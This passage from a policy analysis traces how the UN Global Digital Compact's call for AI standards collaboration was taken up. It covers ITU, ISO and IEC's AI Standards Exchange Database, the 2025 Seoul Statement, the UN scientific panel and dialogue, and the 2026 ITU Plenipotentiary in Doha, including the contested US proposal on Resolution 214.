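The drafters removed the fund's target sum in June and the fund itself in July. The adopted text partly restores it by asking for financing options that take into account the Advisory Body's recommendations on a global fund. Negotiators therefore added a reference to the Advisory Body's work between 11 July and 22 September, but they put it in the paragraph on financing and left the paragraph on standards alone.

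The gap probably exists partly because the General Assembly can create a UN panel or dialogue by its own decision, while ISO, IEC and IEEE are outside the UN and don't take instructions from it. Even with ITU, a UN agency, states only "invite" support for the Compact within its existing mandate. This explains why states could not order a set of common definitions, but they could still have opened a forum and invited the standards bodies to join, much as the dialogue is open to "all relevant stakeholders".

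Governments followed up the Compact's commitments to the panel and the dialogue with negotiations that began in January 2025 and had reached a fourth revised draft by that July, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The dialogue has since met, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) examines what its first meeting implies for human rights. The call in paragraph 58 led to no comparable process among governments, and any effect it had depended on the standards bodies.

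### The review in 2027

States also scaled back their plans to review the Compact. The zero draft proposed a high-level meeting every two years, starting in the General Assembly session that began in September 2025, with a negotiated declaration on progress each time. The May draft proposed a single meeting in the session opening in September 2026. The adopted Compact postpones the meeting to the session opening in September 2027 and bases it on a progress report by the Secretary-General. The General Assembly's president is to appoint two co-facilitators in the current session to settle how the meeting will work.

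The review's stated purpose includes identifying "emerging opportunities and challenges", which is broad enough for a government to propose an exchange. But in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Schoemaker (2026) warns that a procedural decision could fix the scope before the next Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027, while few people are paying attention. Schoemaker, who works at the UN's university, argues that standards contain the assumptions of those who write them and that everyone else pays to adapt. A narrow review would check whether states and organisations had done what the Compact calls for, which on AI standards is only collaboration.

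## What ITU, ISO and IEC have done since October 2024

ISO, IEC and ITU responded to the Compact and the Advisory Body's report about three weeks later, on World Standards Day (14 October 2024), by announcing an International AI Standards Summit. South Korea's standards agency would host it in Seoul in December 2025. ANSI's *Advancing AI Standards Collaboration* (2024) links the summit to both UN texts and correctly attributes the idea of an exchange to the Advisory Body.

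### New Delhi and ITU's reading of the Compact

ITU's members met in New Delhi that week for the assembly that sets priorities for its standards work every four years. They agreed eight new resolutions and made AI one of the priorities, according to ITU's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability* (2024). At an event held alongside the assembly, which ITU counts as the first International AI Standards Summit, ITU, ISO and IEC proposed, as the World Standards Cooperation, to set up an "AI Standards Exchange Database" by 2025. The Advisory Body had used "exchange" to mean a forum that would keep a register as only one of its tasks.

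The idea for an AI standards exchange came from the Advisory Body's report. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025) incorrectly states that paragraphs 58 to 60 of the Compact "proposed the establishment of an AI Standards Exchange".

The two texts came out three days apart, so a drafter could easily have confused them. The mistake is convenient for ITU, because member states adopted the Compact, while the Advisory Body's members spoke only for themselves. An official relying on ITU's account would conclude that governments had asked for an exchange and that ITU had delivered it. On the database's website, ITU says more loosely that the Compact and the New Delhi assembly's resolution on AI "reinforce" the database. That claim is easier to defend, since a shared catalogue is a form of collaboration.

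### What the database contains

The three bodies launched the database on 11 July 2025, with ITU in the lead. Their partners are IEEE, the AI Standards Hub and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical protocols. The Advisory Body had planned a somewhat larger role for IEEE. The Hub's involvement partly addresses the concern that the database would duplicate the Hub's catalogue.

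Each entry gives a publication's title, publisher, committee, abstract, type, date and status. Users can search by industry, application and "human-AI activity" (the human activity that an AI system automates). A hospital buying software that analyzes X-rays could look under health care instead of guessing which committee had written something relevant.

ITU explains that each entry in the database links to a page where readers can download the publication or find out how to buy it. The database does not store the publications. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) points out that the text of IETF protocols is free to everyone. Readers still have to buy ISO/IEC's transparency taxonomy.

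The database had over 700 entries in 2025, over 800 by March 2026 and more than 870 by mid-2026. These figures exceed the 117 standards in the Advisory Body's chart, probably mostly because the database has broader criteria for what counts as an entry. It accepts drafts, national standards, technical reports, papers and guides, and it covers organisations that the chart left out, such as IETF.

ITU's total depends heavily on what is counted. The chart gave ITU 79 standards. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which its Secretary-General sent to the governing council in March, gives more than 470 "AI standards and related publications", either published or in development. ITU is very unlikely to have approved almost 400 new standards in 21 months, since the chart shows it adding 32 in all of 2023. The March report also attributes more than 150 AI-related Recommendations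 to a single study group, on multimedia. That is nearly twice the chart's figure for all of ITU, so ITU is probably also using a broader definition of AI.

If the database holds all of ITU's 470 items, they make up more than half of it, so its total, like the chart's, is probably weighted towards telecoms. The growth since launch is also hard to interpret, because standards bodies can submit their publications through an online form and some additions may be old documents.

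Including drafts inflates the count but makes the database more useful, because a committee can discover that another organisation is working on the same subject while both can still change their texts.

### Definitions, evaluation and gaps

The database is not a register of definitions, since ITU lists no field for how a publication defines a term. Someone who searched for "transparency" might find both ISO/IEC 22989 and IEEE 7001, but would have to read both to see that they define the term differently. ITU's description doesn't mention any agreed definitions or a group responsible for agreeing on them.

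ITU does not describe any evaluation of the standards. An entry shows whether a standard is in force or still a draft, but not whether companies use it, whether its tests work, or whether the committee that wrote it included anyone from a low-income country.

The search categories could help someone look for gaps. Forty entries on AI in telecoms and none on AI in prisons, for example, would be worth investigating. But an empty category might only mean that a standards body had not submitted its work, and ITU has not assigned anyone to check.

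Some of this work goes on elsewhere in ITU. The March report describes a group looking for gaps in how people measure and test the environmental footprint of AI workloads. One of ITU's study groups also has a new standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems. ITU is therefore addressing a gap the Advisory Body identified, but through its ordinary groups.

In 2025 ITU said it would set up a coordination committee, made up of representatives of the contributing standards bodies, to oversee the database's governance, its updates and the information each entry must contain. The Advisory Body had listed technology companies, civil society and the scientific panel as participants in the exchange, but the plan gives them no seats of their own on the committee. A consumer group that wanted the database to record definitions, for example, would have to persuade the standards bodies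 to add them.

This is a poor way to run a forum that is supposed to judge the standards bodies' work, though it is reasonable for a catalogue because the bodies know their own publications best.

### The Seoul summit

At the Seoul summit on 2 and 3 December 2025, ITU, ISO and IEC issued the Seoul Statement, which makes four commitments. They promised to take account of socio-technical questions when they develop standards and to deepen their understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other. They also promised to strengthen an inclusive community around standards and to work with governments and companies on building AI skills and capacity.

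The first two commitments closely reflect the Advisory Body's concerns, but the wording on human rights is cautious. A committee could satisfy it by improving its understanding of human rights, without checking how a draft standard on face recognition, for example, would affect privacy.

The third commitment partly provides the broad participation that the Advisory Body wanted. But bringing more people into existing committees does not in itself let outsiders evaluate what those committees produce. Capacity building was not one of the exchange's tasks, and none of the four commitments includes common definitions or a joint search for gaps.

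### The UN meetings of 2026

Two of the bodies that the Advisory Body wanted to work alongside the exchange began operating in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel in February, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against it. The panel first met online on 3 March. It presented its findings in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for 6 and 7 July, according to ITU's March report. According to IISD, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growth and capabilities. ITU's annual AI for Good summit followed the same week.

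That warning matters for standards, because a safety test that takes a committee years to agree on may be out of date when it is published. ITU is well placed to give the panel the advisory role that the Advisory Body had planned for it, because ITU leads the database and, together with UNESCO and the UN's technology office, serves as the secretariat for both the panel and the Dialogue. Yet ITU's descriptions of the database include no role for the panel. If the panel found that a popular safety test no longer worked on new models, the test's entry would have no field for that finding.

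Meanwhile, ITU moved further into policy. In July it created a commission of governments, companies and international organisations to make recommendations on AI access, trust and use, according to TeleSíntese's *UIT cria comissão global para acelerar adoção e governança da IA* (2026).

### What states wanted from ITU in Doha

ITU's member states had a chance to set limits on this work at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, from 9 to 27 November 2026. The conference meets every four years and is ITU's highest decision-making body. It adopts ITU's strategy and financial plan, elects its leaders and revises the resolutions that guide its work, but it does not write technical standards. Only member states make decisions. Companies and civil society groups attend as observers who cannot vote and have few chances to speak, so they have much less influence there than companies have in the study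 groups.

The main text on AI was ITU's *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, whose title links AI to "telecommunications/information and communication technologies". This ties AI to ITU's traditional field, but only loosely, because almost any AI system could count as an information technology.

States and regional groups submitted six proposals to change the resolution, and the American one went furthest. Anthony Rutkowski of the firm Netmagic Associates writes in a CircleID opinion piece, *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, that the American proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. He traces the original resolution to two 2022 proposals, a joint US-Canadian one and a European one, so the United States was trying to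 narrow a text it had helped to start.

The new name came from President Trump, who told the UN in September that US documents would call AI "super intelligence" (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). He also rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026).

A ban on ethics work could have affected ITU's standards as well as its policy work. It would not have threatened a method for predicting network faults. But a government could have objected that ITU had no mandate for a test for bias in hiring software, because such a test combines measurement with a judgement about fairness. The socio-technical standards that ITU had supported in Seoul would have been the hardest to defend. The ban might have left such standards to ISO, IEC and IEEE, which would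 suit a government that prefers industry-led standards.

The other five proposals came from the African Telecommunications Union, the Arab states, Australia, the European group CEPT, and China together with India and Viet Nam. Rutkowski calls them all modest. CEPT also includes telecoms authorities from many countries outside the EU, so its proposal only roughly indicates the EU's position.

China's interest in a wider role for ITU is clearer in *New Res (AI)*, an undated page from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, a regional organisation. The page concerns a common proposal for a new resolution on ITU standards work to ensure "Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness" in telecoms and information technology. A Chinese representative led the work, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran. Safety and trustworthiness go beyond network engineering, but the proposal stayed within ITU's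 field.

Before the conference, the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, took a middle position: it supported ITU studies on AI if they stayed within the agency's technical remit and did not duplicate other standards bodies' work. The database meets these conditions fairly well because it sends readers to other organisations' publications. ITU's newer standards work on the security and identity of AI agents is more open to the objection of duplication, since other bodies could reasonably claim the same subjects.

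The United States remained involved in ITU despite its proposal. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, won a second term as Secretary-General unopposed, and the United States kept its seat on the council that controls ITU's budget. China also won a seat. The council seats have some importance for the database because ITU's secretariat had asked in March for extra money for AI. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Alexander (2026), a former US official, writes that Europe and the Trump administration are cooperating at ITU despite strained relations, and thinks that open battles with Russia and China over internet governance are fading. The dispute over AI ethics suggests that some of the argument about ITU's proper role has moved to that subject.

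### What states agreed in Doha

The conference ended in consensus. In *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, Gibson (2026) reports that states agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support international AI standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient communications technology, and help developing countries build AI skills. ITU can therefore continue its work on AI standards, and it has the clearest support for those that improve networks. Gibson's summary of the AI decisions does not mention ethics, human rights or a standards exchange.

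Of ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that ITU posted a provisional version on 27 November but restricted it to authorised users. The public accounts therefore do not show whether any part of the American ban survived. They still use the term "AI", which is weak evidence that the renaming failed. The summary does not mention ethics, which could be a concession to the United States, but ITU's priorities for AI standards may have been technical from the start.
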